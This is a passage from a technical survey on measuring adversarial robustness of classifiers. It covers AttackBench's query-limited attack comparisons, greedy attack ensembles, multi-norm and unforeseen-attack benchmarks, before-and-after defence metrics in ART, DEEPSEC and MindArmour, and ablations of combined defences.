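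*Auto-ART* still cited these figures in April 2026, but they are for models from 2024 and early 2025. Coding agents have improved greatly since then, so the figures no longer show what agents can do.

In 2025, using an agent to attack a defence already cost only $0.51 to $3.74, depending on the model. At that price, designers could attack their own defences before publishing them, and a leaderboard could re-test every entry whenever a better model came out. The leaderboard could also accept the random and non-differentiable defences that RobustBench excludes, and have the same agent tailor an attack to each one within the same time limit. The scores would then be easier to compare than those from different human experts, as long as the leaderboard stated the model and the time limit.

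A failed attack would still be weak evidence that a defence is robust, especially if the agent never got the code to run. Poor code would also limit how many defences anyone could re-test. Carlini and colleagues found 211 varied defence papers with public code, but could run the defences from only 46 of them after a few hours of work on each.

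## How the choice of attacks, code and compute changes the result

Two evaluators can test the same network with the same norm and perturbation budget and still report different robust accuracies, because they ran different attacks, used different code for the same attack or allowed it different amounts of computation. Two recent benchmarks measure how much these choices matter.

### One query limit for every attack

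Papers that propose a new attack usually show that it beats older ones, but each paper uses its own networks, settings and amount of computation. Giving every attack the same number of steps does not make the comparison fair, because some attacks need one forward and one backward pass per step, while others restart several times or run an extra search inside each step. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) therefore limited every attack to 2,000 queries per image. Each forward or backward pass counts as one query, so an ordinary gradient attack can take about 1,000 steps.

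Cinà and colleagues tested 20 attacks in 102 implementations, counting each norm separately. The code came from six public libraries and from the attacks' inventors. They ran all 102 on five CIFAR-10 networks and 35 of those on four ImageNet networks as well. One network for each dataset was undefended. They used each implementation's default settings, but changed the number of steps for some attacks to fit the query limit.

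AttackBench places a counter around the network without changing the attack's code. When an attack has used up its queries on an image, the counter returns a correct prediction and a gradient of zero, so the attack can finish without crashing but cannot improve further. The software then keeps the best altered image found. This avoids a bug that Pintor and colleagues had found in several libraries, which returned the last image rather than the best one.

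For fixed-budget attacks such as PGD, AttackBench uses ten runs per image to find the smallest budget that works. For ℓ∞ it starts at 1/255, doubles the budget after a failure and halves it after a success. Once it has found one budget that fails and one that succeeds, it switches to binary search between them. The ten runs share the 2,000 queries, so each run gets about 100 gradient steps.

### Attack optimality

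To score an attack, Cinà and colleagues compare the area under its robustness curve with the area under the combined curve of all the attacks tested:

optimality = (clean accuracy × ε₀ − area for this attack) ÷ (clean accuracy × ε₀ − area for all attacks combined)

Here ε₀ is the smallest budget at which the combined curve reaches zero. In the earlier ten-image example, clean accuracy is 0.9 and ε₀ is 14 (in units of 1/255), for a product of 12.6. Attacks A and B each have an area of 7.2, and the two combined have 6.6. Each attack therefore has an optimality of (12.6 − 7.2) ÷ (12.6 − 6.6), or 90%. An attack that breaks nothing up to ε₀ has an optimality of 0%. An attack's final score is its average optimality over all the networks tested.

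An attack would score 100% if it matched the best result in the pool on every image, even if those results were not the true minimum perturbations.

| Norm | Best attack on CIFAR-10 | Best attack on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | σ-zero, 98.4% | σ-zero, 99.8% |
| ℓ1 | PDPGD, 93.2% | APGD, 98.0% |
| ℓ2 | DDN and APGD, 92.9% | DDN, 98.6% |
| ℓ∞ | targeted APGD, 97.6% | targeted APGD, 99.2% |

σ-zero, PDPGD and DDN are gradient attacks that look for the smallest successful change. No attack reached 100% under any norm, which supports the practice of combining several. The one-step attack FGSM had an optimality of only 62.9% under ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10. Small differences in score can also hide large differences in cost. Under ℓ1 on ImageNet, PDPGD scored 97.3%, less than a point below APGD, in a third of the time.

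### The same attack in different libraries

The widest gaps were between implementations of the same attack. Under ℓ1 on CIFAR-10, APGD had an optimality of 90.9% in its inventors' code. The version in the AdvLib library performed about equally well, but the version in IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) scored 26%.

Cinà and colleagues traced this gap to one default setting. ART starts APGD from five random points, while the other two versions start from one. The extra starts use up the queries while the search is still testing large budgets, so the search ends before it reaches smaller ones. ART's version still fooled the networks on 98.8% of images when changes of any size counted, but its changes were much larger than necessary.

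The 26% is therefore partly due to the query limit. Without that limit, an evaluator testing a single budget would normally get a stronger attack from five starts than from one. Still, the result shows that a default that helps in one kind of test can spoil the results of another. Cinà and colleagues advise practitioners to check an implementation carefully before relying on it.

On ImageNet under ℓ∞, APGD scored 97.0% in AdvLib and 39.1% in the original code. AdvLib uses the DLR loss by default, while the original uses cross-entropy, but the two versions performed similarly on CIFAR-10, so the loss may not fully explain the gap. Some implementations of FAB and the Carlini–Wagner attack compute the gradients of two logits separately, although a single backward pass could compute the gradient of their difference. This uses an extra query per step, so fewer steps fit within the query limit.

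One library's version of DeepFool crashed when an image's label equalled the number of classes, and another library's ℓ0 attack crashed because it read past the end of its data.

The results of the attack introduced in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* can depend on both its settings and its code. Its inventors ran it with eight settings and five repetitions per setting, then kept the smallest change for each image. Using one setting instead of eight made the results about 4% worse, and using one setting with a single repetition made them 15–19% worse. In AttackBench, the Foolbox library's version of the attack fooled the CIFAR-10 networks on only 38–43% of images, even with no limit on the size of the change. It used fewer than 1,000 of its 2,000 queries on average, so a lack of computation probably does not explain the failures.

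Settings also affect older attacks. In the same paper's tests, the Carlini–Wagner attack performed almost 50% worse when its learning rate was ten times too high or too low.

### Dividing queries among several attacks

AttackBench gives every attack the same number of queries. This makes the comparison fair, but it wastes queries when an evaluator wants to combine attacks, because some make nearly all their progress within 200 queries while others keep improving. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues look for the best way to divide a fixed number of queries among a pool of attacks.

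Their pool has seven attacks that search for the smallest successful change. One is a new version of APGD that adjusts its budget as it runs, shrinking it after a success and enlarging it after a failure. Each attack can also aim at any of the nine most likely wrong classes, and most can start from five random points. A single run may use up to 1,000 queries. A greedy algorithm builds the combination:

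1. Start with no queries assigned to any attack.
2. List every way to raise one attack's share to a higher multiple of 100 that still fits the total.
3. For each option, divide the rise in average optimality by the number of queries added.
4. Adopt the option with the highest ratio, and repeat until the queries run out or nothing improves the score.

The algorithm chose combinations of attacks for totals of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image. Under ℓ∞, for example, the smallest combination uses 800 queries for the FMN attack, 800 for the new APGD with cross-entropy and 2,400 for the new APGD with DLR. Each larger combination extends the smaller one, so an evaluator can start with 4,000 queries and continue the same run later.

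Scionis and colleagues used 30 robust networks, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, with 1,000 images each. They chose the combinations on 17 networks and compared them with AutoAttack on the other 13. The table gives averages over those 13. The last column compares robust accuracy at the standard budget. A negative number means the new combination found more errors than AutoAttack.

| Norm | AutoAttack optimality | With 4,000 queries | With 12,000 queries | Robust accuracy with 12,000 queries, compared with AutoAttack |
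|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 97.8% | 97.8% | 98.9% | −0.6 points |
| ℓ2 | 97.1% | 98.8% | 99.6% | −1.5 points |
| ℓ∞ | 99.2% | 99.3% | 99.6% | +0.2 points |

Under ℓ∞, the norm that most robustness papers use, AutoAttack was very close to the best result in the pool, and at the standard budget it was slightly stronger than the new combination. The new combination improves on AutoAttack most clearly under ℓ2. For one ImageNet network trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks, accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 3.0 was 20.3% under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the new combination.

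The optimality scores favour the new combinations in two ways. First, the best known result on each image comes from the same pool of attacks as the combinations, but that pool excludes two of AutoAttack's four parts, FAB and Square Attack. Second, AutoAttack tests one budget at a time, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten budgets per network and joined the results with straight lines. Wherever the true curve falls below these lines, they make AutoAttack look weaker than it is. The accuracies at the standard budget avoid both problems, but they favour AutoAttack because the greedy algorithm optimises the whole curve rather than that one point.

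Compute is harder to compare. AutoAttack skips images that it has already broken, so its average number of queries per image on the 13 networks ranged from 192 for a network with no robustness to about 7,000 for a very robust one. Those queries cover only one perturbation budget, whereas the new combinations use a fixed total number of queries to produce the whole curve.

An evaluator can also use the nested design to reject a weak defence early. More queries can only lower a measured curve, so if a new defence's curve after 4,000 queries is already below an established defence's curve after 12,000, more queries on the new one cannot reverse the order. In one example, a CIFAR-10 network's curve fell below that of the network it was compared with at every ℓ∞ budget after a third of the full computation. The conclusion is still provisional, because a better attack might lower the other defence's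 curve.

All the attacks in the pool need useful gradients. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot reliably evaluate a defence that masks its gradients or contains non-differentiable parts. For such a defence, AutoAttack's gradient-free Square Attack may find errors that the pool misses.

### Ranking defences over the whole curve

Scionis and colleagues also rank the defences themselves. For each image, they take the minimum perturbation measured on every network and keep the largest. The result describes an imaginary defence that is as robust on each image as the best network in the pool. The Defense Optimality Index (DOI) compares a real defence with it:

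DOI = area under the defence's robustness curve ÷ area under the imaginary defence's curve

Networks P and Q, whose curves crossed in an earlier example, had areas of 6.1 and 7.4 on ten images. If the images are in the same order for both networks, the larger of the two distances for each image are 0, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 12, 14, 16 and 18, which gives the imaginary defence an area of 8.9. P's index is then 6.1 ÷ 8.9, or 69%, and Q's is 7.4 ÷ 8.9, or 83%.

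The index depends on which networks are in the pool. If someone added a third network with much larger distances on a few images, the scores of P and Q would both fall, although neither network had changed. Their order would stay the same, because every score has the same denominator. Ranking by DOI is therefore the same as ranking by mean minimum perturbation, which puts Q above P because of a few very large distances. The order can still change if a stronger attack shortens the distances on some networks more than on others. In practice, the strict order was the same at all three query totals in six of the eight combinations of norm and dataset.

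The argument for such an index is that the ranking of defences changes with the perturbation budget ε. Scionis and colleagues ranked the networks with AutoAttack at ten budgets. Under ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 defences moved by at least five places across budgets. Under ℓ∞ on ImageNet, all ten defences moved by at least two places.

However, changes in rank can exaggerate the instability. At very small budgets the order mostly follows clean accuracy, and at very large ones nearly every network's accuracy is close to zero, so differences of a point or two can move a network several places. With 1,000 images, differences that small may be due to chance. Under ℓ∞, the study found only one pair of networks whose order reversed at budgets above the standard one.

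### Defences trained for one norm

The choice of norm can change a result far more than the choice between good attacks. The table shows five of the CIFAR-10 networks from *Adversarial Frontiers* under the 12,000-query combinations. The perturbation budgets are 12 for ℓ1, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 8/255 for ℓ∞.

| Trained against | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 7.8% | 62.7% | 66.7% | 7.8% |
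| ℓ2 | 43.6% | 77.1% | 44.0% | 43.6% |
| ℓ1 | 51.7% | 62.2% | 35.7% | 35.7% |
| ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | 40.3% | 58.9% | 36.0% | 36.0% |
| ℓ0 | 0.3% | 7.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The network in the top row has the highest DOI of all 20 under ℓ∞, but an ℓ1 attacker defeats it on more than 90% of images. The network in the bottom row ranks first under ℓ0 and has almost no robustness to ℓ∞ changes. These networks also differ in size, training data and age, so the table does not isolate the effect of the training norm. Those differences may explain why the lowest score of the network trained only against ℓ2 is higher than that of the network trained against all three norms.

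An attacker who can choose the norm separately for each image can do more damage than the last column suggests. Union accuracy accounts for this by counting only the images that a network classifies correctly under every norm. It depends on the budget chosen for each norm, so union accuracies measured with different budgets are not comparable. *S2O* (2026), which proposes a change to adversarial training, reports results for two sets of budgets, one with 2/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2, and the other with 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 1.5 in ℓ2. The ℓ1 budget is 12 in both.

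Training a single network against several norms often forces a compromise between them. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Robust CurveMoE*, try to avoid this with a network that contains several specialised parts and sends each image to one of them. They start from a network trained against ℓ1 and another trained against ℓ∞, find a path of intermediate networks between the two, and build the specialised parts from networks along that path. Union accuracy was 2.4 percentage points above the best earlier method's on CIFAR-100 and 2.1 points above on a 100-class version of ImageNet. These gains are much smaller than the gaps between norms in the table.

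### Attacks that the defence has not met

Besides making pixel changes bounded by a norm, attackers can bend an image slightly, shift its colours or exploit the way JPEG compression stores it. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) built a set of ImageNet tests from such changes, including four new attacks, and found that existing defences gave little protection against attacks not used in their training.

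In *MultiRobustBench*, Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023) tested 16 defended CIFAR-10 networks against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each, or 180 attacks in total. Three types use the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms. The others include bending, recolouring, JPEG-based changes and attacks that limit a learned measure of how different two images look to a person.

Some of these attacks are much harder to resist than others, so a plain average of accuracies would be difficult to interpret. Dai and colleagues instead compare each defence with a specialist, a small network trained against that one attack:

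competitiveness ratio = 100 × the defence's accuracy under the attack ÷ the specialist's accuracy under the same attack

The best defence, a network trained against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ with extra data, had an average ratio of 67.8 over all the attacks, so it kept about two-thirds of the specialists' accuracy. A network trained only against ℓ2, also with extra data, scored nearly as high, at 65.4.

The worst case was far lower. When Dai and colleagues took each defence's lowest ratio over the 180 attacks, the highest was 3.3. A specialist's accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so each defence was at most 3.3% accurate against at least one attack. Random guessing among ten classes would be 10% accurate. This worst case is generous to the defences, because it assumes that the attacker uses the same attack on every image.

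The figure is low partly because the test is broad, and one attack at one strength is enough to determine it. It is still informative because the specialists show that a network can resist each attack when its designers expect it. Attacks that move pixels were the hardest to resist on average. Against elastic distortions, one such attack, no defence had an average ratio above 38.5.

Dai and colleagues also found that methods that help against one norm may not help against many attacks. Larger networks and more data had driven much of the progress on RobustBench, but among networks trained with the perceptual measure, the two smaller designs generally had higher ratios than the two larger ones. Longer training raised the average ratio but lowered the worst one. Adding a million synthetic images raised the average and barely changed the worst.

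A follow-up, *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025), updates an existing network as new attacks become known. Retraining from scratch for each new attack is slow and takes a lot of compute, and methods that aim to resist unknown attacks from the start do not reach high robustness across many attacks. According to *Auto-ART*, the follow-up's experiments cover more than 100 combinations of attacks, but these all come from a fixed list, so the experiments do not guarantee robustness against an attack that nobody has thought of.

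### What a report must state

Carlini and colleagues ask researchers to report every attack they applied along with its settings, especially the number of iterations. They prefer a short table of varied attacks, each carefully adapted to the defence, to a long one full of near-duplicates. For someone else to reproduce a robustness figure, the report also needs the exact trained network and the following details:

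- **Norm and budget.** The report should give ε together with the scale of the pixel values. If the test covers several norms, it should give a budget for each and explain how it combines the results.
- **Attacks.** The name alone is not enough. The loss, step size, number of steps and target classes all affect the result, and so does the rule for counting a success if the defence is random.
- **Code version.** The report should name the library, its version and any default that the evaluator changed. "APGD" could refer to code with an optimality of 90.9% or 26% in the same test.
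- **Queries.** A total of forward and backward passes per image, including those spent on restarts and on searching for a budget, is easier to compare than a number of steps.
- **Restarts.** The number of random starts and their seeds belong in the report, as does whether the evaluator kept the best result for each image or averaged the runs.
- **Test inputs.** The report should identify the images as well as count them. AttackBench records a digital fingerprint of each one, so that others can check that they have the same images without anyone having to redistribute them. Sample size matters too: *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024) found gaps between results on small test sets and on a new set of a million images.

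## How tools report the effect of adding or removing a defence

To measure how much a defence contributes to a system's robustness, an evaluator has to test the system with and without it, because a robustness figure for the finished system does not show the effect of each defence. IBM advertised its Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) for such comparisons when it released the software on 17 April 2018. In the launch post, *Adversarial AI*, on IBM's Security Intelligence website, Muppidi (2018) wrote that ART would provide "benchmarks for the increase or decrease in efficiency" with each proposed change of defence. "Efficiency" here meant the defence's effectiveness, not its speed.

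### Defences as a list of settings

ART wraps a network in a classifier object, which gives attacks access to the network's predictions and gradients. In version 0.4.0, according to Nicolae and colleagues, the user switched on some defences by passing a list of names when creating this object, which otherwise ran without defences. For example, "featsqueeze4" reduced each colour value to 4 bits, "smooth" smoothed the image, and "labsmooth" replaced the training labels with less certain ones.

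To measure the effect of a defence, the user creates two objects from the same network, one with the defence in its list and one without, and runs the same attack on both. The effect under that attack is the difference in accuracy. Nicolae and Sinn (2018) wrote that the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) differed from similar projects mainly in its focus on defences and on combining them.

Listing a defence does not guarantee that it is active during the test. Label smoothing works only through training, so adding it to a trained network has no effect until the user retrains it. For a time, ART's JPEG compression did not run at prediction unless the user turned that option on. Anyone who overlooked this could have compared a network with itself and concluded that compression makes no difference.

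ART has gained evaluation tools since its launch. NewReleases' *ART 1.5.0* lists a tool that draws a robustness curve with PGD and checks for possible gradient masking, and its *ART 1.20.0* lists the GREAT Score, a robustness measure that uses generative models. The latest version listed on pepy.tech's *adversarial-robustness-toolbox* page is 1.20.1, from July 2025.

Like ART's older metrics, these tools each evaluate one classifier at a time. To measure a defence's effect, a user has to run them twice, with and without the defence, and compare the results. The user also has to choose a suitable attack, and ART's defaults are not always safe, as its weak APGD results in AttackBench showed.

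### Answers gained and lost

DEEPSEC, the platform by Ling and colleagues, has five measures that compare a network before and after a defence. Huawei's MindArmour library implements the same five. Three of them count correct answers. If f is the original network, f_d is the defended one and both classify the same n inputs, then

CAV = accuracy of f_d − accuracy of f

CRR = (1/n) × the number of inputs i for which f(xᵢ) ≠ yᵢ but f_d(xᵢ) = yᵢ

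CSR = (1/n) × the number of inputs i for which f(xᵢ) = yᵢ but f_d(xᵢ) ≠ yᵢ

CAV stands for classification accuracy variance, but it measures a change in accuracy, not a statistical variance. CRR is the share of all inputs on which the defence corrects an error, and CSR is the share on which it introduces one.

Suppose a network classifies 920 of 1,000 inputs correctly. A defence corrects 30 of the 80 errors but makes 50 of the 920 correct answers wrong, which leaves 900 correct. CRR is 3%, CSR is 5%, and CAV, which always equals CRR minus CSR, is −2 percentage points.

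A different defence that corrects no wrong answers and makes 20 right ones wrong would also have a CAV of −2 points, but it would change far fewer predictions. Having fewer changes matters to anyone who relies on the system's existing answers. It also makes the measured loss more certain, with a 95% margin of error of about ±0.9 points instead of ±1.7.

All three measures divide by the total number of inputs, which can make a large effect look small. The defence in the example repaired 37.5% of the network's errors, but its CRR is only 3% because the network made few errors to begin with.

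According to MindSpore's *mindarmour.adv_robustness.evaluations*, the documentation of MindArmour's evaluation tools, the function for these measures takes only the original and defended networks' predictions and the correct labels, and does not run an attack. CAV gives the change in clean accuracy if the predictions are for unmodified images, and the change in accuracy under attack if they are for attacked images. The latter depends on which network the attacker targeted when making the images.

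### Changes in confidence

The other two measures compare the probabilities that the networks assign to each class. Both use only the m inputs that the two networks classify correctly:

CCV = (1/m) × the sum over these inputs of |P(yᵢ) − P_d(yᵢ)|

COS = (1/m) × the sum over these inputs of JSD(P, P_d)

P and P_d are the probabilities from the original and defended networks. CCV (classification confidence variance) is the average change in the probability of the correct class. COS (classification output stability) compares the probabilities of all classes using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures the difference between two distributions and is zero when they are identical. A higher COS therefore means a less stable output, despite the name.

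MindSpore's documentation includes an example with three inputs and four classes. The table gives the probability that each network assigns to the correct class.

| Input | Original network | Defended network | Defended network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 70% | right |
| 2 | 70% | 60% | right |
| 3 | 80% | 10% | wrong |

The original network gets all three right, so CAV is −33 points, CRR is 0% and CSR is 33%. CCV is 10 points because one probability rose by 10 points and the other fell by 10. CCV ignores the direction of these changes, so it can't show whether a defence makes a network more or less confident.

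With natural logarithms, COS is 0.045. Input 2 contributes about eight times as much to this as input 1, because the defended network gives a 20% probability to a wrong class that previously had none. Input 3 changed the most, but neither measure includes it. A defence could therefore make most of a network's answers wrong and still have a good CCV and COS.

COS is a poor guide to robustness, although MindSpore describes a defence with a lower COS as more successful. A defence that does nothing has a COS of zero, the best possible score. Guo, Bao and colleagues (2021), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework for Deep Model Robustness*, calculated CCV and COS for several adversarially trained networks and found that both became comparatively high as robustness increased. They suggest that this reflects the trade-off between accuracy on ordinary images and accuracy under attack. CCV and COS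 therefore describe a side effect on ordinary images and are unsuitable for ranking defences by robustness.

MindArmour has separate measures for defences against black-box attackers, including the change in attack success rate and the rate of false alarms on harmless queries. It also records how many queries an attack needs with and without the defence. If a defence raises this number from 10 to 60, it stops an attacker who is limited to 50 queries but not one who is allowed 100, so a report needs to state the query limit.

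The library can also plot several metrics on one radar chart, but the size of the shape has no consistent meaning. On four of the axes in the documentation's example, higher values mean a more successful attack, while on the fifth they mean a less successful one. The example also labels the defended network's values "before" and the original network's values "after".

### Replaying old adversarial examples

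An evaluator can make adversarial examples once, on the undefended network, and test every defended version on the same images. This takes little computation and suits software that compares predictions on a fixed set of inputs. But it measures only whether attacks on the undefended network transfer to the defended ones. An attacker who knows about the defence can make new images for the defended network.

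DEEPSEC tested its 13 defences by replaying adversarial examples made for the undefended model, although Ling and colleagues described the tests as white-box. Carlini compares this to judging the cipher RC2 by an attack built to break the cipher DES. Ling and colleagues concluded that all the defences were more or less effective, but Carlini notes that known attacks had already reduced most of them to 0% accuracy.

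Results from Guo and colleagues show how far the two kinds of test can diverge. They attacked an undefended CIFAR-10 network and four versions with different kinds of adversarial training. TRADES balances accuracy on ordinary images against stability under attack, and AWP also perturbs the network's weights during training. The third column gives accuracy on images that PGD altered to fool another network.

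| Training | Clean | Images made for another network | AutoAttack on the network itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.4% | 20.9% | 0.0% |
| PGD adversarial training | 78.7% | 77.1% | 34.5% |
| TRADES | 75.8% | 73.9% | 35.5% |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 74.5% | 73.4% | 37.7% |
| AWP | 79.9% | 78.2% | 50.3% |

The transferred images lower each defended network's accuracy by less than 2 points, so all four defences look almost perfect, and they rank in order of clean accuracy. When AutoAttack targets each network directly, AWP still comes first, but the other three appear in reverse order.

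Replay can also make a defence look harmful. On ImageNet, the undefended classifier had 70.6% accuracy on adversarial images made for another network, while the PGD-trained one had 26.6%, an apparent loss of 44 points. Under AutoAttack, they scored 0.0% and 0.2%, so neither had useful robustness. Guo and colleagues warn that transferred attacks may be a poor indicator of robustness, especially on large datasets.

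Replayed images are still useful as an extra attack, and the evaluator can combine their results with those of the new attack image by image.

### Faults in the code and the comparison

DEEPSEC's results also depended on faulty code. Carlini compared some of DEEPSEC's attack success rates on handwritten digits with those from other implementations and earlier papers.

| Attack | DEEPSEC | Comparison |
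|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 30.4% | 66%, Carlini's own code on the same network |
| JSMA | 76% | 95%, the official code in the CleverHans library |
| Basic iterative method | 75.6% | 100%, earlier work |
| PGD | 82.4% | 100%, earlier work |

JSMA changes a few influential pixels, and the basic iterative method is an earlier form of PGD. All four attacks appeared weaker than they were, so any defence tested with them would look stronger than it was.

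The platform's version of adversarial training had the opposite problem. Mądry and colleagues had trained large networks only on adversarial examples, which Carlini says requires 83 passes through the data. DEEPSEC used a smaller network, mixed in unmodified images and stopped after 20 passes. It then ranked this defence below a weaker form of adversarial training, contradicting earlier results. A before-and-after test can therefore undervalue a defence if the evaluator implements it badly.

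DEEPSEC also tested defences against attacks they were never claimed to resist. It used ℓ∞ budgets of 0.1 and 0.2 on CIFAR-10, about three and six times the usual size, and tested defences built for ℓ∞ against ℓ0 and ℓ1 attacks. Testing a defence outside its threat model can give useful information, but Carlini argues that evaluators must state explicitly that they are doing this.

Carlini examined four attacks and one defence in DEEPSEC's code and found at least one significant flaw in each. He advised against using the platform to evaluate defences until someone had confirmed that the rest of the code was correct. His criticism applies to how DEEPSEC produced its predictions. The formulas for CAV, CRR and CSR still give valid comparisons if the images come from a sound attack on each network.

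### Twenty-three metrics

Guo and colleagues argue that accuracy alone does not fully describe a defence, and they combine 23 metrics in one framework. The framework includes the five before-and-after measures, and it also covers how visible the changes to the input are, how confident the network is in its wrong answers, its accuracy under natural corruptions, and properties of its structure.

Some of the metrics measure how much of the network a set of test images exercises. For each neuron, the evaluator records the lowest and highest outputs during training. Boundary coverage is the share of these limits that at least one test image pushes a neuron's output past. Under an ℓ∞ PGD attack on CIFAR-10, it was 27.8% for the undefended network and 7.2% for the PGD-trained one, so the attack pushed fewer of the defended network's neurons outside the range recorded in training. The difference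 may help explain what the training changed, but it doesn't show whether the network's answers are correct.

Another metric, empirical boundary distance, measures how far an image can move in random directions before the network's answer changes. It averages the shortest distance found for each image. On CIFAR-10, the undefended network scored 3.5 and the four defended ones scored between 9.0 and 10.0. On ImageNet, however, the two highest scores were 45.2 for adversarial logit pairing and 35.2 for the undefended network, and both networks had 0.0% accuracy under AutoAttack. Random directions usually miss the ones an attacker would choose, so a network can have a large average distance and still not be robust.

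Reporting more metrics also makes results easier to misread. Guo and colleagues define white-box "adversarial accuracy" as the share of attacked images that the network gets wrong, but their tables give the share it gets right. They write that ℓ∞ attacks are less visible than ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, but their CIFAR-10 results show larger changes and lower similarity to the original under ℓ∞. They also call TRADES the most robust method on small datasets under almost all attacks, although AWP outperforms it under every white-box attack in their CIFAR-10 table.

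The framework's most useful contribution to testing a defence is the range of conditions it covers. Guo and colleagues recommend testing with ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks, natural corruptions, and attacks that do not need gradients. An evaluator can follow this advice without using all 23 metrics.

### All four combinations of two defences

An ablation is a test that removes or adds one component at a time. For two defences, A and B, a complete ablation covers four systems: one with neither defence, one with only A, one with only B, and one with both. Each system needs a new attack adapted to the defences it contains.

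Results for thermometer encoding and adversarial training on CIFAR-10 show why all four are necessary. The figures for the defended networks come from the attacks by Athalye and colleagues. An undefended network has about 0% accuracy at this budget.

| Training | Without thermometer encoding | With thermometer encoding |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | about 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial | 47% | 30% |

An evaluator who compared only the undefended network with the full combination would find a gain of 30 points and might recommend using both defences. The other two results show that adversarial training provides all of the gain and that the encoding reduces it by 17 points. These networks were not trained in a single experiment, so the exact loss is uncertain.

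The interaction between two defences is the difference between their combined gain and the sum of their separate gains. If R is robust accuracy, then

interaction = R(both) − R(only A) − R(only B) + R(neither)

In the example, the interaction is 30 − 47 − 0 + 0 = −17 points. If the interaction is not zero, a defence has no single contribution, because its effect depends on what is already in the system.

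The gains from two defences often don't add up because both protect the same images. If one defence protects 30% of the test set and another protects 25%, the two together may protect only 30%. Robust accuracy also can't exceed clean accuracy, so a second defence may not be able to raise it much. In other cases, one defence weakens the other, or a single change to the image defeats both.

The attack has to be equally thorough on all four systems. Accuracy under attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy, so the difference between two such measurements can be larger or smaller than the true difference. Suppose a defence appears to raise robust accuracy from 40% to 50%. If the attack missed errors on 2% of the images without the defence and 15% with it, robust accuracy actually fell from 38% to 35%. Popovic and colleagues found a reversal of this kind with parametric noise injection once their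 attack averaged gradients over the noise. If the undefended network's accuracy under attack is 0%, its robust accuracy is also 0%, so missed errors can only exaggerate the gain.

If a defence changes the training, each combination of defences needs its own training run. Two networks trained with the same method can differ by chance, so the evaluator should repeat the training with several random seeds. Network size, training data, test images and attack computation should stay the same, or their effects will mix with that of the defence.

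Testing every combination of components takes eight tests for three components and 1,024 for ten, so researchers often remove one component at a time from the full system. *DiffuseDef* (2024) does this for a classifier that sorts news articles by topic and is defended with adversarial training, a diffusion model that removes noise, and ensembling. The table gives accuracy under three attacks on text.

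| System | TextFooler | TextBugger | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 84.5% | 86.0% | 84.6% |
| Without ensembling | 64.2% | 65.8% | 54.9% |
| Without denoising | 57.1% | 58.4% | 47.7% |
| Without adversarial training | 80.3% | 80.9% | 80.5% |

Removing denoising from the complete system causes the largest drop, up to 36.9 points, while removing adversarial training causes a drop of at most 5.1. Adversarial training may still be effective on its own, since denoising and ensembling may protect the same inputs. The table covers four of the eight possible systems and omits those with one component or none, which are needed to tell whether adversarial training is ineffective or overlaps with the other defences.

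### Combining weak defences

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested whether several weak defences can be combined into a strong one. They designed their attacks with knowledge of every component and searched for the smallest successful change to the input, measured by ℓ2 distance.

One of the systems was feature squeezing, which makes two simplified versions of an image. The first has fewer colour levels, which removes small changes to many pixels. The second is passed through a median filter, which removes large changes to a few pixels. The system classifies the original image and both simplified versions, then rejects the input if the three sets of probabilities differ too much. Its inventors had reported 99.74% detection accuracy on handwritten digits, using attacks that were not designed to evade the defence.

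He et al. fooled every version of the system on every image in the tests below. The table gives the average size of the changes they needed.

| Defence | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| Fewer colour levels | 3.86 | 0.945 |
| Median filter, 2 by 2 pixels | 1.57 | 0.205 |
| Both, used as a detector | 4.76 | 0.601 |

If the two separate effects added up, the combination would require an average change of 4.05 on digits and 0.936 on CIFAR-10. The measured change is larger on digits and much smaller on CIFAR-10. However, the combination includes more than the two parts, because the detector also requires the three predictions to agree.

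The CIFAR-10 result suggests that the attack on colour reduction alone was too weak. The network gave very similar probabilities, with and without colour reduction, to images that got past the combined detector. Most of these images would therefore probably also fool the network that uses colour reduction alone, and their average perturbation size was 0.601, compared with 0.945 for the attack on colour reduction alone. He and colleagues could have checked this by replaying the images on that network. Their attack on colour reduction ignored the rounding step when computing gradients and relied on finding images that happened to survive it.

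The altered CIFAR-10 images also had a lower average disagreement score than the originals (0.168 compared with 0.225), so lowering the detector's rejection threshold would have caused it to reject many harmless images.

The second system, for handwritten digits, combined a general classifier with specialists that each handled a subset of the classes. To make all the relevant classifiers agree on a randomly chosen wrong class, He and colleagues needed an average change of 2.50, which was 81% more than for an ordinary network. Some of the increase may come from requiring a particular wrong class instead of any error.

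### Why the detectors failed together

He and colleagues also combined three CIFAR-10 detectors that different groups had designed independently. The system rejected an image if any of the three objected. To attack it, they treated "rejected" as an extra class with the logit

Z(rejected) = (D(x) + 1) × the highest ordinary logit

where D(x) is the largest of the three detector outputs and is positive if any detector objects. When the highest ordinary logit is positive, "rejected" wins exactly when D(x) is positive. A standard attack can then look for an image that the system assigns to a wrong class other than "rejected". The average change needed rose from 0.11 without detectors to 0.18 with all three.

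To see why the combination helped so little, they made images to evade one detector and tested them on the other two. The table identifies each detector by the first author of its paper.

| Images made to evade | Evade Gong | Evade Metzen | Evade Feinman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gong | 100% | 43% | 96% |
| Metzen | 51% | 100% | 92% |
| Feinman | 21% | 18% | 100% |

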